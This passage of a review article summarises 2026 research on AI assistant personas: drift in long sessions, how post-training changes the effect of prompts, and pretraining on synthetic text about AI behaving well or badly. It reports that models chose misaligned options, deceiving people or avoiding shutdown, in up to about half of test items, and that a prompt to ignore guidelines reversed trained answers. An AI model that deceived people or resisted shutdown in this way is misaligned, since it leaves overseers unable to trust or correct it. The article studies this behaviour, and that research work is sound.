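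Capping several layers cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests, including one of emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about isolation, the capped Qwen still offered emotional support but encouraged the user to connect with other people. So a model doesn't seem to need to leave its default persona to give good emotional support. The users were simulated and none of the models was among the most advanced, so these results need to be confirmed with real people and current chatbots.

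Other studies suggest that the subject of a conversation is only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues found that models were stable in short coding conversations, but *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models and found substantial drift in some of them during very long coding sessions, one of which had 9,643 steps. Summarising the earlier part of the session did not reliably restore the original persona, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored it.

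*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with older adults and labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns as drift. In sessions about physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of turns at the start to 38% a little after halfway. In the more personal sessions, it never exceeded 11% when the topic was social wellness or 6% when it was the user's past. But the study defined drift as a departure from the assistant's function, boundaries or process, so a reply labelled as drift could still be close to the Assistant as Lu and colleagues use the term.

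### Fine-tuning changes what prompts can do

Training also affects how strongly a model responds to a prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of persona prompts before and after post-training. Depending on the model pair, the average effect after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its original size. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. In an instruction such as "reply as a caring older woman", the word "woman" could therefore lose influence while another word gains it.

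Prompts used during training also affect what a model learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that the spread of a new behaviour depends on how the persona in the training prompt relates to the default one. It cites a case reported by OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model. If developers train a model to be affectionate only when a system prompt asks for a close friend, they can't assume that it will stay formal under other prompts.

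A single sentence in the prompt can also reverse a trained answer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) repeatedly asked a small model, OLMo 2 1B, whether it was conscious. The finished model denied it 23 times out of 25. When instructed to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. Preference training had roughly halved such claims in answer to direct questions, so the prompt brought back claims that training had suppressed. This counts against the layered account's third claim, that prompts work only within limits set by training. But the result comes from one small model and one unusual question, and a trained tendency to comfort people might be harder to reverse.

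### Assistants in the pre-training text

The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also unclear. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 already introduced itself as an AI assistant, so it had probably learned some of an assistant's manner from text by or about chatbots.

Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in training data to measure how much of this learning takes place before post-training. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, an older collection of 383 billion tokens, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection similar to the one used for OLMo 2. In the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens.

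Over the whole of pre-training, the OLMo 2 base model wrote about chatbots and other AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. By the end of pre-training, it used "I" to mean an AI in only 1.8% of continuations, and after SFT this rose to 31.1%. The base model had learned the character from its pre-training data, and SFT made the model much more likely to write as that character. The result depended heavily on format. The finished model wrote as an AI in 33.8% of cases with the hidden markers that show whose turn it is, but in only 5.2% without them.

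This is good evidence for the persona selection model's order of events, at least in a small model. But it concerns how a model describes itself, and a base model that rarely calls itself an AI might still have picked up the chatbot habit of opening with "I'm so sorry to hear that".

### Changing what a model reads about AI

A more direct test is to change the text about AI, keep the later training the same and see whether the finished model behaves differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They added synthetic articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the data, to the usual text. One version described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and another described them behaving badly. A third model learned from text with most discussion of AI removed.

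Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Text about AI | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
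| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT and preference training, which used more than two million conversations. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. A default that seems to come from fine-tuning can therefore depend partly on the text the model was trained on beforehand.

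The bad examples made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that text about malign AI makes the finished assistant more malign, but the increase lasted through post-training only in some of the versions where the researchers added the text late.

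In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced the Assistant during pre-training by inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of documents. Each reflection followed a special marker for the assistant and was based on a written constitution. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

Models that saw these reflections from the beginning followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The benefits shrank when the later example conversations didn't match the persona. The missing step, which the researchers call "persona binding", is for post-training to connect the assistant to the character from pre-training. So an early change can depend on a later stage to take effect.

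The two studies reached different conclusions about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples near the end of pre-training. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections late helped models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards but did not improve their choices in moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in their smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems making decisions much like those in the test, while the reflections commented on all sorts of texts.

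Neither study measured empathy, but one of Minder and colleagues' dilemmas involves a similar conflict between kindness and honesty. An AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It must either report them, which counts as truthfulness, or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug, which counts as care. All the models had received the same post-training, but across many such dilemmas, those that had seen the reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity.
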